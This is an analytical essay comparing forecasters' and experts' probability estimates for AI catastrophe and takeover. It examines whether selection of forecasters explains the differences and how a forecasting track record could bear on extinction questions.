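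| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Even in the rapid scenario, LEAP's experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the XPT's AI experts had given without a scenario. The XPT's AI experts were 30 specialists who volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP draws on several fields, including economics. Because the panels differ, the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

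An overall figure for 2100 has to be estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same wave's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without naming a scenario. Both are about a quarter of the way from the slow-scenario forecast to the rapid-scenario one. Applying the same proportion to the 2100 forecasts gives 4%, which is about twice the XPT superforecasters' figure and a third of the XPT experts'.

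How likely the experts think each scenario is remains in dispute, which complicates the neater approach of weighting the scenarios by likelihood. In an earlier wave, the experts gave the slow scenario 28%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that they had been judging which scenario would best match reality, not how likely each was to come true, and the institute agreed to correct its wording.

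The rapid scenario is LEAP's closest match to Samotsvety's condition that AGI arrives, but it is more demanding because it puts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2070. The median expert's 10% is still only about a quarter of Samotsvety's 38%. The outcomes differ again, because a takeover without mass deaths counts only towards the 38%. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

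The institute's published highlights include no superforecaster median for an AI catastrophe, but they do include one for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability of this at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public, so superforecasters are not simply complacent about AI. Good Judgment's reviewers had taken a similar view of Carlsmith's steps, saying that serious failures were plausible but total ones were not.

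Superforecasters now expect advanced AI about as soon as experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts'. On the XPT's numbers, shorter timelines alone would raise the superforecasters' risk estimate only from 0.38% to about 1%, so it matters more whether their view of the danger has also changed.

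## Testing whether selection explains the high estimates

Samotsvety's founders recruited partly through people they knew, and about half of the team came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often decide that AI risk is a priority. The team's high estimates might therefore reflect who joined rather than their forecasting skill.

### Four explanations

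Four things could produce a skilled team with high estimates, and several of them may be true at once.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| People who already worried about AI joined the team | Members gave high estimates before joining, and members from outside the worried community give lower ones |
| Studying the arguments raised members' estimates | Other good forecasters who study the same material also raise theirs |
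| Members influenced one another | Members' estimates move closer together as they talk |
| Members judge AI better than other forecasters do | They score better on AI questions that have resolved, and other people who forecast AI accurately also tend to see more risk |

Outsiders have good reason to adopt the team's estimate if its members are better at judging AI, and some reason if sound arguments persuaded them. If the members were already worried about AI when they joined, or talked each other into a high estimate, their track record adds little reason to trust it.

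Samotsvety hasn't published what its members believed before they joined, which would be the best evidence about recruitment. Lifland's surprise at how few members were sceptical about AI risk suggests that the founders didn't choose people for their views on AI. They could still have selected for those views indirectly. According to Samotsvety, they invited forecasters who had strong records and wrote "sensible comments", mostly on Good Judgment Open, and added some people through social connections. The team admits that those connections tilted it towards effective altruism. Choosing people for their sensible comments could have had a similar effect, since people tend to find a comment sensible when they already agree with it.

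### Samotsvety's own test

Lifland separately pooled the answers of five of the eleven forecasters because they hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Most of the five previously had little contact with the movement, and one shared its aims but didn't take part.

The answers of the other six can be backed out. The method averages log odds, so the average for all eleven should be the weighted average of the two subgroups. A 25% chance of takeover has log odds of −1.10, and a 14% chance has log odds of −1.82. The average for the six is therefore

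(11 × −1.10 − 5 × −1.82)/6 = −0.50,

which is a probability of about 38%. The same calculation for the other questions gives the last column.

| Question | All eleven | Five not highly engaged before joining | Other six (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 53% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 38% |
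| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 69% |

The two subgroups disagree much more about danger than about whether or when AGI will arrive. On both questions about danger, the six gave odds nearly four times as high as the five did. The five expected AGI somewhat later but thought it slightly more likely to arrive this century.

On its face, the test suggests that recruitment explains some, but not most, of the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. Leaving out the six highly engaged members lowers Samotsvety's estimate for catastrophe given AGI from 38% to 23%. In log odds, that closes about a third of the gap with the 6% estimate from Good Judgment's superforecasters. Differences in definition account for some of the rest.

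But the result is fragile. If Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers among the five, as he did with all eleven, their 14% comes from three people. The figure for the other six could then be from 27% to 49%, depending on which subgroup gave the 3% and 91.5% answers. In the most extreme case, four of the five said 14% and the fifth said 91.5%, and the two subgroups would have the same average, about 27%, if no answers were dropped. This case is contrived, but the published figures don't rule it out.

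The gap could also be luck. The eleven takeover forecasts were so spread out that splitting the members at random into groups of five and six would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. (This estimates the spread from the highest and lowest answers, since the others aren't public.)

The test is also hard to interpret. The team sorted its own members, and "highly engaged" has no sharp boundary. The five had spent weeks discussing Carlsmith's report with the six, and several became more involved in effective altruism after joining the team. If those discussions raised their estimates, 14% is too high for forecasters from outside the movement. But some of the six may have joined the movement because they had studied AI risk and found the arguments convincing. Excluding the six would then remove the people who knew the subject best, along with any who had simply absorbed their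 friends' views.

### Could a random draw of superforecasters look like this?

A simple calculation shows how unusual the team is. Almost all members put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, while only five of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers (24%) put Carlsmith's total risk that high when working alone. Suppose Samotsvety were eleven people drawn at random from a population like those reviewers, and take "almost all" to mean at least ten. The probability is

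11 × 0.238¹⁰ × 0.762 + 0.238¹¹ ≈ 0.000005,

or about one in 200,000.

That overstates the case, because the superforecasters' total was for existential catastrophe and many of them doubted that disempowerment would count as one. Suppose instead that half of all superforecasters would give disempowerment at least 5%. The chance that at least ten of eleven chosen at random would do so is then 12/2,048, or 0.6%. If "almost all" meant nine or more, the chance is 3.3%. Even on generous assumptions, a random draw would rarely produce such a group.

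But the calculation can't separate selection from insight. If the founders recruited worried people, the team would contain improbably many of them. The same would be true if they recruited purely for skill and skilled judges of AI tend to be worried. The formula also assumes that the eleven answers are independent, so members persuading one another could produce the same result.

Worried forecasters were also not especially hard to find. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyzes 163 XPT forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, made by superforecasters and experts. It implies that the 5th percentile was about one in a million. The 95th percentile was 37%, so about eight people in that one tournament put extinction at 37% or higher. A team that knew the right people could have filled most of its places with forecasters like them.

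### Does studying the arguments raise people's estimates?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry or because people who already worry read about it, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

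Following people while they study is more informative, and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. They also recruited eleven concerned people whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended most of the concerned group, several of whom had strong public records on short-run questions.

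The sceptics had far more exposure to the arguments than a typical forecaster. They read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

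| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. No sceptic finished above 2%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4. Another of the six moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which would make little difference to a question like Samotsvety's.

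Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list close to the one the other side had written. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed at least one gap: the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. Samotsvety's two subgroups similarly disagreed much more about the danger from AI than about whether AGI would arrive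 this century.

If studying the arguments were enough to make a good forecaster worried, some of the sceptics should have raised their estimates to 5% or 10%. One commenter called their failure to do so "an extremely strong signal" that the arguments weren't good enough. Ted Sanders, an AI researcher and one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, was sympathetic to this view. He commented that the sceptics could plausibly have gone up by a few points if deeper study had exposed holes in their early thinking.

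The results can't show what proportion of superforecasters would change their minds, because of how the organisers chose the sceptics. All of them had already spent months in the XPT and still put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, so the project excluded anyone whom the arguments had moved by then. The Good Judgment reviewers are better evidence because they didn't have to start below 1%. Their median rose from 0.3% to 1% in eight months, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out during that time. Studying the arguments probably raises estimates a little, but nothing in these projects suggests that it could raise a typical superforecaster's estimate to 25%.

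### Influence from colleagues

The project looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. For forecasters in both camps, one of the most informative was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a shift as a sign of important news. Even so, when people rely on each other's judgment in this way, their estimates are less independent than they seem.

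Discussion can also make forecasts worse, as it appears to have done in the XPT. Participants forecast the cost of the computing power for the largest AI experiment. The domain experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million by the end of the persuasion stages, close to the superforecasters' forecast. By July 2023, a reported estimate already put the cost of one planned Anthropic model at up to $150 million.

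The evidence that Samotsvety's members strongly influenced each other is mixed. If they had persuaded each other about AI risk, they wouldn't still have disagreed so widely. Influence may have mattered more for timelines, where their answers were much closer together, though having seen similar evidence could also explain that. Someone could also have raised everyone's risk estimates without bringing them closer together, but there are no forecasts from before the discussions to check this against.

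### A group chosen for its concern

The leaders of the AI safety field make a useful comparison, because nobody would mistake them for a random sample. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. They gave these probabilities of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100:

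| | AI safety leaders, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% |
| Lowest and highest | 5% and 95% |

The people behind these figures were selected in several ways. People who think AI is safe seldom choose careers in AI safety. The organisers invited people to an event about existential risk, and a critic complained that they had favoured one cluster of views and then given attendees memos by its best-known members to read. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured such views but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. The attendees who agreed to publish their answers may also differ from those who didn't.

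The leaders' median is the same as Samotsvety's 25% for takeover, and the 14% from Samotsvety's less engaged members matches the bottom of the leaders' middle half. We would expect this if Samotsvety were a sample of the same community. But the leaders' question included extinction from any cause, and the surveys were more than three years apart. The two groups could also have reached 25% because careful thought about AI tends to lead there.

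The two groups' estimates match less closely once their timelines are considered. The median leader expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, while Samotsvety's members had given an average of 2041 in January 2023. Most of the leaders therefore treated AGI this century as very likely, so their 25% is close to an estimate of the danger if AGI arrives. Samotsvety's comparable figure for takeover was about 31%. By this rough comparison, the forecasters were at least as pessimistic about AGI as people who work in AI safety.

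Among the leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### Selection among the superforecasters

Selection could also have made the superforecasters' estimates too low. In one large Good Judgment competition, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over seven months, expecting little change is often a good strategy. If people with that habit are more likely to become superforecasters, then superforecasters will tend to doubt any forecast of sudden upheaval, including a correct one. The sceptics in the 2023 project did rely on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They may well be right to, but their scores on short-run questions can't show that.

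Next comes the question of who joined the XPT. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people to answer some initial questions about their views on existential risk. The resulting groups had very different backgrounds:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had attended an effective altruism meetup | 42% | 9% |
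| Had spent over 200 hours on existential risk in the past year | 44% | 11% |
| Dropped out | 51% | 19% |

Selection is a serious problem for the XPT experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI. Many of the experts came from effective altruism, as did half of Samotsvety, and about half of those who started the tournament didn't finish. Anyone who dismisses Samotsvety because of its ties to effective altruism has the same reason to discount the XPT's experts.

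The low median among superforecasters in the XPT doesn't seem to be due to who signed up. Self-selection probably raised the median, if it had any effect, because someone who found talk of extinction silly had little reason to spend months on it. Later groups of superforecasters, including Good Judgment's reviewers, have also given low estimates. In a 2025 survey about faster AI progress, the median superforecaster put "p(doom)" by 2100 at 0.15%, though the survey asked only for an intuitive impression.

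Some participants doubted that the organisers had applied the "superforecaster" label carefully. One believed they had been given it by mistake, and recalled a teammate who thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another had the impression that the selection hadn't been very strict. A few weak forecasters among 88 people would barely move the median, so these complaints don't explain the result.

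Personality could explain some of the disagreement between the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its 2023 project spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often than the concerned participants, which suggests that the sceptics were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the report suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Forecasting tournaments might attract conscientious people, while AI safety might attract people who are open to new experiences. The institute lists this as a subject for future research.

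### Do worried forecasters judge AI better?

If worried forecasters understand AI better, they should be more accurate on AI questions that have already resolved. So far there is little sign of a large advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, though the experts had given AI extinction a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters had.

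On some AI questions the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the XPT, the experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The experts' smaller error is hardly a reason to defer to them on extinction.

Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT as a superforecaster, is a better example of someone who may have understood AI progress better than the other participants. McCluskey thought AI was underhyped in 2022 and couldn't get sceptical teammates to look at the evidence closely enough to see why. The sceptical participants forecast that the largest AI experiment in 2030 would cost $100 million, and the concerned ones forecast $156 million. McCluskey forecast $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. The reported $150 million for Anthropic's planned model suggests that McCluskey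 was much closer than either group. The concerned group's forecast was nearly as inaccurate as the sceptics', so worrying about AI did not by itself make people better at forecasting it.

McCluskey's case also shows how hard it is to separate the explanations, because McCluskey had a good forecast, had thought about AI more than most superforecasters, and belonged to a community of worried people. After spending so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, McCluskey "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances were hype, according to an admission quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues.

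Sanders, by contrast, knows AI well and gives low probabilities. In 2023 Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. Sanders's self-reported forecasting results include a top-15 finish among about 10,000 people in a technology forecasting tournament, first place out of about 1,000 at predicting US economic output, and about $4,200 in winnings from the XPT. Sanders chose which results to list, as Samotsvety did for its own record.

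Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming the earlier ones held:

| Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
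| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

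Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, 80 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for a nearly identical deadline. The estimates differ partly because Samotsvety's definition of AGI could include a system that transformed the world without cheap robots, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to do physical work too. They also expected "stunning advancements" in AI before 2043 and gave much higher odds for later dates.

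The authors acknowledged that multiplying ten numbers can easily produce a low answer. They argued that they avoided the usual errors because their steps didn't assume a particular route to AGI and each probability took the earlier steps into account. Sanders later conceded in comments that their odds of a war over Taiwan derailing progress might be too high, and that they hadn't explicitly allowed for some scenarios that would give much higher numbers.

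So expertise in AI and a good forecasting record don't reliably produce a high estimate of risk. Selection could also explain Sanders's case, since people who think AI will probably kill everyone may be less willing to work at a company building it. But the 0.4% is a forecast about when AGI will arrive and isn't a direct estimate of whether it would be dangerous. Events by 2043 will show whether Sanders or Samotsvety had the better view of AI progress. Samotsvety's highly engaged and less engaged members would still disagree about the danger, because they already roughly agree that AGI will probably arrive this century.

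## Testing whether a track record carries over to extinction questions

Even if selection explained none of the disagreement, a forecasting record would matter here only if skill on ordinary questions carries over to judging the chance of extinction. Nobody can check this directly, because no forecaster has a record on extinction, whether their estimates are high or low. Humanity has never gone extinct, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from, and if it did, nobody would be left to score their forecasts. Most people who have forecast the risk up to 2100 will also be dead by then.

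### What survival to 2100 would prove

Suppose that humanity survives to 2100, and that one forecaster had put extinction from AI by then at 0.38% and another at 25%. (Samotsvety's 25% was for takeover, but treating both numbers as extinction forecasts simplifies the arithmetic.) The low forecaster gave survival a 99.62% chance and the high forecaster gave it 75%, so survival favours the low forecast by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would, in 2100, put 57% on the low forecaster and 43% on the high one.

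Extinction would be far more informative. It would favour the high forecast by 66 to 1, but nobody would be there to notice.

More questions would help if they were comparable, independent and resolved. Take the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and ask how many such questions it would take to favour one over the other by 20 to 1. Each time the event doesn't happen, the odds move towards the low forecaster by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Each time it does happen, they move towards the high forecaster by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9. If the low forecaster is right, the average gain per question in log odds is

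0.9962 × ln 1.027 − 0.0038 × ln 7.9 ≈ 0.019.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so it takes around 160 questions to reach that total. If the high forecaster is right, the average gain is about 0.036 per question, and it takes around 80.

| Forecasts to tell apart | Questions needed if the lower is right | Questions needed if the higher is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% and 3% | 160 | 80 |
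| 3% and 25% | 16 | 9 |
| 0.38% and 25% | 11 | 4 |

The last row is surprisingly encouraging, since a dozen good questions would be enough to separate the superforecasters' figure from Samotsvety's, but even a dozen would be hard to find. Questions about extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 are all about one event. Questions about smaller AI accidents will resolve, but Good Judgment's superforecasters already expected serious accidents. They doubted that any would grow into a catastrophe, and a good record on accidents wouldn't show whether they were right about that.

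*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives much larger numbers. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, you would need on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened), or a trillion under the Brier score.

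Most of that comes from the set-up. Only one question in a hundred separates the two forecasters, and because they answer different questions, the luck in their scores doesn't cancel out. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. This kind of error is therefore detectable in principle, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it undetectable. They are right in practice, because nobody has anything like a thousand resolved questions about very unlikely AI disasters.

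### Points that only survivors collect

A Metaculus user once joked that the best strategy on the human extinction question is to enter the lowest probability allowed, because a forecaster who does so gets the maximum points if humanity survives, and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

The joke is mathematically sound. Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms, so a forecaster who believes *p* and enters *q* ordinarily expects

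*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* = *p*. If only survivors collect, the first term disappears. What remains, (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), keeps rising as *q* falls to zero, and it does so whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks extinction has a 25% chance would score best by saying 0%.

The usual reply is that no forecaster expects to enjoy their points in 2100. One forecaster put the chance that Metaculus will still exist at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that this user will still care at 15%. The product is about one in 11,000, so even a faint wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. That seems right for 2100, though another forecaster thought the estimate of survival was too low. The reply is less convincing for questions with deadlines a few years away, because a forecaster can expect to enjoy those points.

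Narayanan and Kapoor see an incentive in the other direction. They think an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of the range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. But nobody will impose that penalty for an extinction. At most, forecasters might carry over a habit of caution from other questions.

They add in a footnote that the rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range, when the median might better match what we mean by a belief. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% would report about 5%. It's hard to see this as inflation, because if the two figures really are equally credible, 5% is the right number to use in weighing costs and benefits.

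### Reciprocal scoring

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had described the method for use on questions that nobody can settle. In its basic form, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters win larger prizes for closer predictions.

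The paper uses an example about deaths from pandemics over the next century to explain why this might lead people to the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each submit zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three answers match. Matching on any of the three numbers is stable, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone believes that this modelling leads to the same answer, then 500 million is the only number worth submitting.

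The assumption that forecasters will agree if they work hard enough on a question is weak when the question is about AI. After XPT participants had worked for months, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another, the reciprocal group, that the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group was entered in a prize draw that ignored accuracy. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the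 third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

This is good evidence for questions that resolve in a month, but it doesn't transfer easily to the XPT. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so people who tried to match the panel were predicting forecasts that would be scored against real outcomes. On extinction by 2100, the XPT's participants were predicting the answers of people whose forecasts nobody could check.

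The paper also acknowledges that a forecaster who knows something others don't may score best by ignoring it. It proposes large teams as a remedy, because if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help with information that persuades people once they find it, but they wouldn't have helped McCluskey, whose XPT teammates wouldn't look closely at the evidence of fast AI progress.

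### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

In the XPT, people gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports how the best and worst fifths at this task differed on human extinction from any cause by 2100:

| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
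| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that the people who best understood the other side's arguments ended up less worried. If so, this would support the low estimates.

But the pattern could also arise even if no one understood their peers' views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and anyone who does this will predict a group well if their own view is near the group's median. Suppose two people predict the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, 0.38%, by repeating their own estimates of 0% and 25%. The first misses by 0.38 percentage points and the second by 24.6. Under the squared-error prize in the 2021 paper, the second person's penalty is over 4,000 times as large. So in a group with a low median, the best predictors will usually have low estimates themselves. In the same contest among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026,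 whose median was 25%, people with very low estimates would seem to be the ones who didn't understand their peers.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, as they would if they used their own views as a guide. The proponents might also have misjudged the other side because they hadn't listened to it, and the published results don't distinguish between these two causes.

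The link between forecasting skill and beliefs doesn't appear in every study. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computers that might have experiences, found that skill at predicting other respondents' answers was mostly unrelated to respondents' own beliefs about the subject. However, it measured that skill with only two questions.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this kind of measure a "silver" standard and accuracy about real outcomes the "gold" standard. They advise trusting a silver standard only where there is evidence that it is useful, for example because it predicts real outcomes. The two can be compared on the XPT's short-run questions.

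### The 38 questions that resolved

The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 when each deadline is counted separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known answers. These covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September.

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the average probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

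| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models drove all four events, so they were far from independent. Treating them as a single event favours the experts by about 3 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the events were independent would give about 65 to 1. Even 3 to 1 is stronger evidence than survival to 2100 could provide, but it concerns how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is.

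Across all the subjects, though, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters also did not simply assume that things would stay the same, and on two questions they predicted too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both.

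The Forecasting Research Institute found a near-zero correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on long-run risk. This rules out a strong link but not a modest one, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. In the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 questions didn't reliably separate better forecasters from worse ones. Suppose skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions, and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low risk estimates would then show up as about 0.13, which luck alone could easily produce among 169 people.

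### What this does to the inference from skill

The evidence mostly supports the argument's first premise, that forecasting skill is real. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile. But superforecasters did no better overall than specialists. Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Pooling the forecasts into medians made them much more accurate, though even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a person can score well on those by expecting little to happen.

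The study most weakens the second premise, that skill carries over to long-run questions about AI, because the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI questions only three years out. Their view of the danger may still be right, but the result removes the reason for trusting them more than the experts on this subject.

On the third premise, the superforecasters' median is still low, but there is no sign that their skill produced it. Extinction may still be unlikely, but that conclusion needs other support, such as the arguments the forecasters gave. The same goes for Samotsvety's 25% estimate.

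More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts put it at 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The second premise would be stronger if good forecasters kept their edge over decades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Most gave no probabilities, and few could be compared with a simple baseline to show whether the questions had been easy. The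 Good Judgment Project's questions were short-run, so they don't show whether forecasters keep their edge over decades either.

Muehlhauser also looked again at the five-year decline in accuracy in Tetlock's earlier research. It was real but smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed.

Better evidence arrived when some of Tetlock's old questions reached their deadlines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change, over 5, 10 and 25 years. A companion piece, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), measures how well people distinguished the changes that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a change that happened got a higher probability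 than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75% of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, while other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

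Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part over the two rounds, only those three countries became nuclear powers, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The answer scale is a further problem for extinction questions. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero, so forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

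It is also unclear whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or border changes. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical that outsiders miss important things. AI is technical too, which would favour the XPT's experts over its superforecasters. But an AI takeover, like a border change, could happen in many different ways, and specialist knowledge didn't help in forecasting border changes.

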